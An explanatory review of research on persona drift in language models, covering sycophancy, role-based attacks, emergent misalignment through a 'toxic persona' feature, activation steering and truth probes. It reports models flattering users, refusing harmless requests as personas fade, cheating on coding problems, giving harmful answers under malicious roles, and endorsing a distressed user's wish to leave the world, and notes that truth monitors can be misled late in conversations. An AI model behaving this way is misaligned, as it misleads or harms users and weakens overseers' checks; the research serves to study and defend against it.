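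To find out what in the texts caused the shift, the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. On ten selected questions, Grok's answers shifted 90% of the time after it read full conservative texts, and still shifted 83% to 90% of the time with those sentences hidden. A book's general outlook can evidently shift answers on a topic even without its direct arguments, as expected if the text acts as a source cue. But just ten of the relevant sentences, without the rest of the book, shifted Grok's answers 77% of the time, so Geng and colleagues put more weight on the general framing than these figures justify.

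All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them. There seems to be no direct replication on 2026 models. The nearest check is *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), which examined 300 five-turn conversations across ten models. The models kept the same verdict from the first turn to the last in only 31.5% of these conversations. This figure isn't comparable with Geng and colleagues' percentages, because the paper also counted a move from a neutral answer to either side as a change.

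### Assigned personas that fade

A long conversation can also weaken the character a developer assigned. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for any gradual change in the persona a model expresses.

In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds with different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to always be joyful. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction. In 200 of these conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's, which it had picked up only from the partner's replies.

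Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The drop coincided with the drift, but this alone doesn't show that it caused the drift. Less attention to "Always reply in French" could explain a return to English, but the model could only have picked up its partner's joy if the partner's messages also influenced it.

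Later models have the same problem over longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In each dialogue, the user either interviewed the character about its life and tastes or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions there.

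The characters' knowledge, style and consistency declined in both kinds of dialogue, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Their personality scores moved from those of the intended character towards those of the same model without a role. None of the dialogues exceeded the models' context limits, so the character description was still in the input when its influence faded.

Models playing a character also regained the default's strengths and safeguards. At first, they answered more harmful requests than models without a role, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on. In the interviews, they also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Their answers to general instructions improved towards the default's level during the interviews, which fits the earlier finding that roles make models worse at following instructions.

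### Simulated students

A model may still be able to describe its persona when asked, even after the persona has faded from its conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, had five models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms and talk with a friend about school. After every three exchanges, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire about itself, and three of the five models, acting as observers, rated the symptoms visible in the latest part of the conversation. The questionnaire didn't stay in the context, so it couldn't act as a reminder.

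For students with severe symptoms, the self-ratings changed by only 0.1 points on a 36-point scale over nine exchanges, while the observers' ratings fell by 4.0 points. When the researchers replaced the friend's free conversation with set questions about lectures, group work and homework, the observers' ratings fell by 0.1 points.

The model could evidently still describe the student it was supposed to be. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a persona that the conversation still represents and one that speaks in the first person. But Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that the drop in the observers' ratings might not reflect a loss of character. A chat that moves from homework to weekend plans gives a distractible student fewer chances to seem distractible. The set questions may have restored those chances without changing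 the persona.

### What reminders achieve

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders in a similar setting, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, and four models rated the student's symptoms on a 54-point scale after every four messages. Some conversations had no reminders. In others, a hidden message before some of the student's replies either told the model to remember its persona or repeated the whole description. For a third kind of reminder, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote specific corrections.

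| Hidden message | Average score, start → end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 → 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 → 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when drift appeared | 26.6 → 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 → 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when drift appeared | 26.2 → 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific corrections, when drift appeared | 26.6 → 18.9 | 87% |

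Every kind of message slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Sending messages only after signs of drift appeared had no clear advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The percentages leave out the early decline, which happened before the first reminders could take effect and accounted for about 8 of the roughly 20 points lost without reminders.

Each reminder had only a brief effect. It stayed in the context for one reply, and under the fixed schedule the scores typically fell by about five points from one check to the next when no reminder came between them. The student's reply stayed in the context, but one reply in character was evidently not enough to maintain the persona.

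The success of the specific corrections calls for some caution because the model that wrote them saw the ratings for each item on the same symptom scale the researchers used to measure success. It could therefore tell the student to display exactly the behavior the judges were looking for. This is useful if the goal is to keep certain symptoms visible, but it doesn't show that the student became more convincing in other ways.

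Developers who control the network can also increase its attention to the system prompt. Li and colleagues did this by raising the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The method kept the model closer to its instructions but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Early in the conversation, it worked better than repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, but later it worked less well.

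### When a conversation strengthens a persona

The direction of drift depends largely on what the new turns contain. A vampire's shortbread recipe reads much like the Assistant's, so it is weak evidence that the speaker is a vampire and may be evidence against it. If each such answer halves the persona's odds, odds of 16 to 1 in its favor fall to even after four answers. Questions about the vampire's past invite replies that only the vampire would give, which help sustain the character.

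By the same reasoning, requests for ordinary help suit the Assistant character and should keep a model in it, while other conversations can move the model away from it. Lu and colleagues, cited by Ko and Geiping, found more of this drift when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on itself.

But the content of the turns doesn't fully explain why characters fade. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, nearly every question was about the character, yet the characters still faded, though more slowly. If each answer had fitted the character well, the feedback loop should have strengthened the character. The models' impressions may always have been slightly too much like the Assistant, so that each reply added a little evidence for the default. Or the system prompt may have lost influence faster than the replies could replace it. The experiments don't distinguish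 between these explanations.

### Drift, new arguments and agreement with the user

A model may change its answer during a conversation without changing its persona, either because it has been given a good argument or because it is agreeing with the user. The sum over authors helps to separate these cases. A good argument changes what a given author is likely to say next, as when a careful doctor recommends a different drug after reading about a new trial. A change of persona makes a different sort of author more likely. Agreeing with the user needn't do either, since an agreeable Assistant is still the same character when it agrees with two users who hold opposite views.

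Researchers can test whether a model's answer changed because of an argument, the user's opinion, or a new persona by changing one part of the conversation at a time. If the model is responding to an argument, its answer should change back when the argument is removed, and should depend little on who made it. If it is agreeing with the user, its answer should reverse when the user's opinion reverses and the arguments stay the same. If it has taken on a new persona, its style and its answers on topics the conversation hasn't covered should also change.

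Debates mix all these influences. Some of GPT-5's large shift may have been an improvement. Geng and colleagues report that Claude often refused the requests that raised safety concerns and persuaded its opponent that they might be harmful. A model that becomes more cautious after hearing about a real danger has updated reasonably. The reading experiment is better evidence that something other than argument can shift a model's answers, because Grok's answers still shifted when the most relevant sentences were missing.

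Agreement with the user probably explains part of the drift in ordinary chats. In the 300 conversations from *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, the models typically started with a balanced answer and then moved towards the user's side. When the user argued for a view without directly asking for the model's opinion, the models conceded the user's arguments from the first turn. That left little room for drift, so a model that gives stable answers may have agreed with the user from the start.

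Questions with known answers make it easier to tell a mistake from a reasonable update. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses such questions, including medical ones, to test whether persuasive messages can reverse a model's yes or no. If a model abandons a correct answer because a supposed authority disagrees, the change is hard to justify as a response to new evidence. But counting reversals misses changes in confidence that are too small to reverse the answer, and it can exaggerate a tiny change when the model was almost evenly split between yes and no.

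A model has to revise its answers when the evidence changes, so preventing every change would not be a solution. *BeliefShift* (2026) scored models separately on handling justified changes of belief and on resisting drift. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o had the highest score for justified changes, 0.83, but scored only 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted drift better, at about 0.8, but handled justified changes less well. A test that rewarded only stability would have missed this trade-off. Both models are old by now, so their scores are weak evidence about current products.

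## What changes inside the network

A conversation can change a model's character without changing its weights, so the difference must lie in the numbers the network computes from the text. Researchers can record these numbers, compare them between personas and alter them while the model runs. Their experiments test whether prompts, conversations and fine-tuning work through the same internal quantities, and whether a model that plays someone with false beliefs changes how it represents the facts.

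### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A network passes text through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B. For every token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer reads these numbers and adds an adjustment to each. Within a layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's list separately.

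To find the direction for a trait, researchers average the activations over answers that show the trait, average them over answers that don't, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

where h is the list of activations. Suppose a network had only three activations per token. If cynical answers average (5, 2, 1) and ordinary answers average (1, 2, 4), the difference is (4, 0, −3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0, −0.6). A new answer's position along this direction, called its projection, is the sum of its activations multiplied by these three weights. The cynical average has a projection of 3.4 and the ordinary average −1.6. An answer with activations (4, 7, 2) has a projection of 2.0, so it's closer to the cynical answers. Its middle number doesn't count, because cynical and ordinary answers didn't differ there.

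Both sets of answers should be to the same questions. If the cynical answers were about politics and the ordinary ones about cooking, the direction would mix cynicism with politics. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, therefore put each question to a model under two opposed instructions, such as one for unconditional agreement and one for honest support. They then trained six models to stay low along the resulting direction, which made the unwanted personas hard to bring out but moderately reduced general ability. Training against particular answers worked much worse. In one test on an impolite persona, it made the old answers less likely, but the score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100 because the model was rude in other ways instead.

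A probe is a classifier that predicts a property from the activations, like the one that identified the author's type in Andreas's encyclopedia. It usually gives the log odds of the property. To check whether a direction affects the network's behavior, researchers steer along it and see whether the behavior changes. In the small example, adding five times the direction moves an ordinary answer's projection from −1.6 to 3.4, the cynical average. If the text also turns cynical, the direction can cause cynicism. Steering too strongly produces incoherent text, so researchers usually limit the strength.

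### Where a persona word takes effect

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced where changing one word of a role instruction takes effect in Llama 3.2 1B. They had the model answer about 14,000 multiple-choice questions as a "good student", a "bad student", an "Asian student" and so on. The roles had tiny effects on accuracy. The model did worse with negative adjectives than with positive ones, but the average difference in the probability of the right answer was only about 0.3 percentage points.

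The researchers then selected questions that the model answered correctly as one student and wrongly as another. In a technique called activation patching, they ran the model in the second role and overwrote one component's activations with those from the first role. If this change makes the right answer more likely relative to the other options, that component, or a later one that depends on it, helps produce the difference between the roles.

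Patching had its largest effects in the first few MLP layers and in attention layers 9 to 11, near the middle of the network. In the first MLP layer, patching only the adjective's token had almost as large an effect as patching every token, but the effect at that token faded quickly in later layers. The early layers affected the answer only through later ones. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers turn the adjective into a richer description, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer.

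The early part of this account is less surprising, because copying the adjective's earliest activations is nearly the same as swapping the word itself, and the adjective was the only difference between the two prompts. The patching results cover only questions where the role changed the answer, and only models with at most 3 billion weights.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used descriptions of whole traits to look for corresponding directions in a model's activations. They report finding directions for evil, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and the tendency to make things up. Adding a direction induced the trait. The direction's strength in the activations could also rise or fall with the system prompt, examples in the context and the training data.

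This is some of the most direct evidence that fine-tuning resembles conditioning, because a prompt and a training set change the same internal quantity. The "evil" direction also breaks down into narrower components, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, which are active on pre-training text containing examples of them. But two models can have the same projection onto the "evil" direction and still differ along thousands of others, so a shared direction doesn't prove that prompting and training leave a model in the same state.

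### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they drew up 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked 240 questions under five system prompts for each role. They discarded answers in which the model didn't play the role and averaged the activations from the rest at a middle layer. They also averaged the activations from answers the model gave as itself.

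Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the next such line, and so on. Only 4 to 19 lines accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first line was nearly the same in all three models, with the bard and the ghost near one end and the reviewer and the consultant near the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the line's length from the consultant's end, but it was much closer to the middle on the other main lines.

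The researchers then defined the Assistant axis as the average for the default Assistant minus the average for all fully played roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the first line. Some of the averages used to find that line came from answers in which the model partly took on a role but still called itself an AI. Including them may have helped make similarity to the Assistant the main difference.

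Lu and colleagues tested what the axis does by steering models along it. They gave the models roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger or economist, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it answered in the debugger role as Alex Carter, a programmer with over a decade of experience, and in the economist role as someone born in São Paulo. Gemma took on nonhuman identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both equally often. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

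The axis also affects safety. Prompts that assigned a malicious role got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for similar questions without the role. Steering the model towards the Assistant substantially reduced harmful answers. The model usually still engaged with the question but suggested something harmless.

The axis exists in some form before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models more often wrote as a therapist, a consultant or another helper, and less often as someone with a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to have got much of its character from helpful people in the pre-training text, and its association with being an AI later.

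Other directions can also separate the Assistant from its alternatives. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast between Assistant and role-play answers, but only as a measuring scale, and does not claim that it is the only true Assistant direction. The study found internal features that move a model between answering as the Assistant and role-playing, including some that are almost inactive during ordinary Assistant answers. The study suggests that playing a character may partly use the same mechanisms as writing a story.

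### Which conversations move a model away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track three models through conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. In the coding and writing conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis, with slight drift. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved far towards the other end. This happened with each of the three models that played the user.

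The kinds of message that went with high and low positions on the axis were fairly consistent.

| Messages that kept the model near the Assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe its experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
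| Practical how-to questions | Emotionally vulnerable disclosures |

The content of a user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, which would limit the feedback loop in which a model's own replies keep it in character. But their analysis didn't use the previous position as a predictor, and a distressed user tends to send one distressed message after another, so the influence of the latest message is hard to separate from that of everything before it.

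A model can return to the Assistant's range quickly, as one conversation shows. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it complied with unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen was back in that range and refused half the time when asked how to get a fake passport.

The researchers started 2,750 conversations with different roles and harmless questions, then asked harmful ones. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more harmful answers tended to follow, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. The correlation is moderate because a character can be unlike the Assistant and still be good. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

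To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum projection, τ, and corrected any activations below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. Applying this "activation capping" at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers picked these settings after comparing many on the same kinds of test, so the result may slightly overstate the benefit.

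The researchers also replayed troubling conversations with capping, keeping the user messages the same. In one of the original conversations, Llama gradually came to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, its replies treated the messages as signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek other people's company. Most users in the multi-turn experiments were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning.

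Coding doesn't always keep a model in its default character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long sessions where they worked on code as agents. Many of them drifted, some strongly and others weakly, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. A single reminder largely restored the intended manner, but compressing the earlier context did not reliably do so. These findings don't directly conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, because the conversations took place in a different setting and *ContextEcho* scored behavior instead of activations.

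### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice changes GPT-4o's internals. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and work out what each one represents from the texts that activate it most. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on pre-training text.

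The researchers recorded the features' activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly produced malicious or unethical answers. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with these ten features reduced such answers.

The strongest of the ten features is feature 10, the "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it is also active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Fine-tuning on bad data increases its activity too. A prompt and a training set can therefore both work through a feature that pre-training had already linked to such characters. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

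The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study, but the researchers had chosen the feature because it rose in misaligned models, which weakens this evidence. Experiments that mixed good and bad training data provide stronger evidence. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same misalignment test.

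No single feature accounts for all the bad behavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but didn't make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. Each training set increased activity in a different mix of features. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

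The change was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to about 0.5%. We would expect both results if the earlier training had mainly made an existing character more likely. On the wider range of tests, though, some misaligned behavior remained somewhat above its original level.

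Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and it brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to near its original level. Fine-tuning also weakened features linked to safety and to being an assistant. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

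These methods may overstate how much of a persona comes from pre-training. Wang and colleagues' features came from pre-training text, so they were best suited to finding what the model had learned there. Marks and colleagues argue more generally that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, and so more likely to be found.

### Does the model represent different facts?

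The directions described so far concern character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a conversation also changes how a model represents facts. They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave Gemma 3 27B each question with each possible answer in turn. They then trained a probe on the activations at the answer token to tell factual answers from false ones. The training questions covered general knowledge, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "yes" was the correct answer to half of them.

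To measure how well the probe separates the answers, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

For each question q, a⁺ is the true answer, a⁻ is the false one, and φ is the probe's log odds that an answer is factual. If φ is 3 for the true answer and −2 for the false one, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the values are −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe gives the false answers higher log odds overall than the true ones.

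Before studying conversations, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, and they included two examples. The margin turned negative, even for general science questions. A probe trained only on ordinary questions may therefore detect the answer the model is likely to give, which is usually the true one. So the researchers trained a new probe to identify the true answers both to ordinary questions and on opposite day, and used it for their main experiments.

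They then inserted two conversations that Gemma had never had, as if it had written the assistant's replies. One, from an earlier paper, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

| Questions | No earlier context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
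|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The probe showed the same split. The margin for general facts stayed roughly level, while the margin for questions about the conversation's subject turned negative. The scoring treats a model's claim to have conscious experiences as false, which is open to dispute. The correct answers to the chakra questions are less disputable, and the change was larger on those questions.

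The shift didn't depend on who had written the conversation. When the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the representations changed in much the same way. The model's size seemed to matter more, since the effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma and the 4-billion-weight version changed little.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and Gemma's representation flipped back and forth as it took each side. Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilization inside the sun, and it moved more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

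The researchers added one more exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the assistant criticizes its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions recovered considerably but stayed negative.

### Role play or changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role play. They suggest that a change of belief would be a deeper change in the model's knowledge, and that it would be odd for such a change to reverse with every turn of an argument. It would also be odd for a conversation to change a model's beliefs equally whether or not the model had written it.

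Alternatively, one could say that the beliefs did change, but only within the conversation. A fast reversal shows that a belief is short-lived, as expected in a system that starts again from the text for every answer. If believing a claim just means being in a state that leads one to answer as if it were true, Gemma believed the claims about chakras by the end. The two sides mostly agree about what the network did but disagree about what a state must do to count as a belief. A useful requirement is that the model rely on the claim in other reasoning and defend it when challenged, which Lampinen and colleagues didn't test.

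It's also unclear what the probe detects. It may be detecting what the current speaker sincerely believes. Someone playing opposite day says false things without believing them, so a probe for sincere belief would pass that control. Its output would also change for claims about chakras but not for claims about sound in a vacuum, switch with each side of an argument, and barely change after a story, since a writer needn't believe the story. This fits the view that models infer who is speaking, but the experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

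*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. They used a truth probe to compare false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

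Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Prompting alone also had little effect, although the model took on the character's identity every time. When the researchers wrote a false belief into the fine-tuned model's reply and then questioned it, the model defended the belief only 14% of the time. More intensive character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. In a model made broadly misaligned by narrow fine-tuning, the score of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. This model defended a wider set of false statements 56% of the time and relied on them in later reasoning 82% of the time.

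Role play seems to leave most of a model's representation of truth unchanged, while some kinds of training alter it. But even prompting had some internal effect. For all 15 characters, scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for falsehoods the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe might track how plausible a statement is in context rather than whether the model believes it.

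Their small effect from prompting appears to conflict with the reversal in Gemma. This may be because the assistant itself argued for the claims in question in Gemma's conversations, whereas a role instruction mostly describes who the character is. The studies also used different models and kinds of claims.

Lampinen and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions, and they don't know the mechanism behind the change. They also read the activations after the answer had been given, so the representation they measured may not have caused Gemma's answers. Asking the question might itself have changed the role the model was playing.

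A separate steering experiment used activations from just before the answer. Steering along a direction that normally made Gemma say yes had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation, though not after the one about consciousness. A monitor that uses a fixed "factual" direction could therefore classify false claims as true late in a conversation, and steering to correct them could make them worse.

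The same worry applies to any direction that researchers find in short exchanges and use in long ones. Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant axis from single answers and then used it to follow whole conversations. When they replayed conversations, holding activations near the Assistant still made late answers safer, which is somewhat reassuring. But they replayed only a handful of cases, and steering worked as expected in only one of the two conversations that Lampinen and colleagues tested.

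## How different the personalities and worldviews are

Playing a role seems to leave most of a model's representation of truth unchanged, so two personas that sound like different people may differ in little more than wording. If the difference is deeper, each persona's answers to related questions should be consistent with each other and stay much the same when the questions are repeated. Its actions should match its description of itself, and an outside judge who sees only the text should be able to tell it from other personas.

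A language model given a persona usually answers personality questionnaires much as the persona's description suggests. Whether it also acts, judges and writes differently depends on the role instruction, and often on the model.

### Personality questionnaires

Researchers often give language models questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The questionnaires have several items for each trait, so a persona gets a high or low score only if its answers are consistent. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about what these scores mean. Some researchers, including Serapio-García and colleagues in 2023, think the scores meaningfully reflect how a model behaves. Others attribute them to the training data or the wording of the prompt.

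In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight post-trained models play 1,144 invented personas. The profiles covered 26 kinds of attribute, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and each persona had a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. In five models, the correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire score was above 0.9, so the personas in these models mostly answered in the assigned direction.

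These five models also exaggerated the differences between personas with high and low levels of a trait. The researchers measured these differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. It averaged 7.7 to 13.7, depending on the model. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, so two averages can differ by at most 4 points, and a d of 13.7 requires a typical spread of less than 0.3 points within each group. Two highly extraverted personas therefore got nearly the same extraversion score, even if they differed in age, country and everything else.

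Xiao and colleagues compare these values with typical differences between groups of people, which are about 0.1 to 0.5. But those groups weren't selected for the trait being measured. A fairer comparison is between the most and least extraverted thirds of a population, which differ by about 4.1 if scores follow a bell curve. The models still exaggerate by this standard, but much less.

### From self-description to action

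Han and colleagues tested whether a persona's self-description predicts how it behaves. They told 12 post-trained models to be agreeable, which strongly raised the models' ratings of their own agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95). Agreeable people tend to go along with others, so the researchers also measured sycophancy. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after being shown a user's opposite opinion. The agreeable persona had no detectable effect on how often the models switched to the user's side (coefficient 0.03, p = 0.67).

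The researchers also compared the models' self-ratings under ordinary system prompts with their behavior on several tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in human studies, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model matched the expected direction 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance, though all of these models are now old.

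Personas changed actions much more in a recent medical simulation. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) had language models play the seven members of a spine surgery department discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The initial reports on each patient were identical in every run. Only the instructions for the chair, who made the decision, and the chair's deputy changed.

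The researchers wrote two versions of each persona. One gave rules of conduct, such as deciding quickly and dismissing objections. The other described only personality traits and didn't mention treatment, tests or the patient's family. The last two columns of the table are for the version with rules.

| Chair's persona | Operate now, with rules | Operate now, traits only | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
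|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | – | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% | 90% | 86% |

The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. Under every persona, at least 88% of decisions included surgery in the plan. Traits alone produced 57% of the autocratic persona's effect on immediate surgery and 76% of the avoidant persona's effect.

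The trait descriptions made the autocratic chair commit early and the avoidant chair order more tests. With rules, the autocratic chair also ignored more warning signs and often left out a backup plan, while the avoidant chair usually involved the family in the decision. Traits alone had little or no effect on these last three behaviors. Bai and colleagues note that each of the three would break a norm of medical practice, and suggest alignment training as one possible explanation.

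This result may differ from the sycophancy result because the chair's description bears more directly on the action. The instructions said that the autocratic chair tends to stop weighing evidence once it has formed a view, which suggests an early decision, while an agreeable person can still disagree politely. The two studies also used different generations of models, which could explain the difference too, so comparing them doesn't establish which explanation is right.

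### Repeating the question

The autocratic and avoidant chairs' three decisions on a case agreed far more often than those of a chair with no persona, but this doesn't necessarily make them more stable. The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 93.3% of runs and more tests in the other 6.7%. If it had chosen at random in those proportions, three runs would have agreed in 0.933³ + 0.067³, or about 81%, of cases, barely below the observed 85%. Without a persona, the runs agreed twice as often as chance would predict.

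The autocratic persona was therefore stable mainly because it made the same choice for almost every patient. One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking had worsened over two years. He had a compressed spinal cord, and his brain scan suggested hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid. Without a persona, the chair reached three different decisions in three runs, while the autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The patient's real doctors performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later had to drain the fluid.

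To measure stability in free writing, Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times, then calculated how much of the variation in seven language features came from differences between personas. The share ranged from 17% to 51% across models, so in most models, introductions by the same persona varied more than the personas differed from each other. The most stable model, Qwen3 4B, reached 51% with introductions that followed a rigid template. The study did not compare the models with people on this task, and a person might also write three quite different introductions.

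### Political and moral views

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) explored using language models to simulate samples of survey respondents. According to Xiao and colleagues, other early studies, including *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), found that simulated respondents don't match the distribution of human opinions and vary too little. Zhou and colleagues found that simulations often get even the direction of a difference between two groups wrong.

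A political label can still change answers a lot, as it did on the Political Compass Test. To see whether politics also affects moral judgments, Xiao and colleagues had their personas rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. On average, a persona's political ideology explained only 0.2% to 0.5% of the variation in the answers to a scenario. The higher figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07.

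These results are compatible because many moral questions have no obvious partisan answer and the label was only one of many attributes in a long profile. Without human ratings of the same scenarios, we can't tell how much politics should have mattered.

Some of the uniformity is hard to defend even without a human comparison. Qwen3 4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 scenarios. To measure the variety of answers, the researchers used

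E = 1 / Σ p_c²

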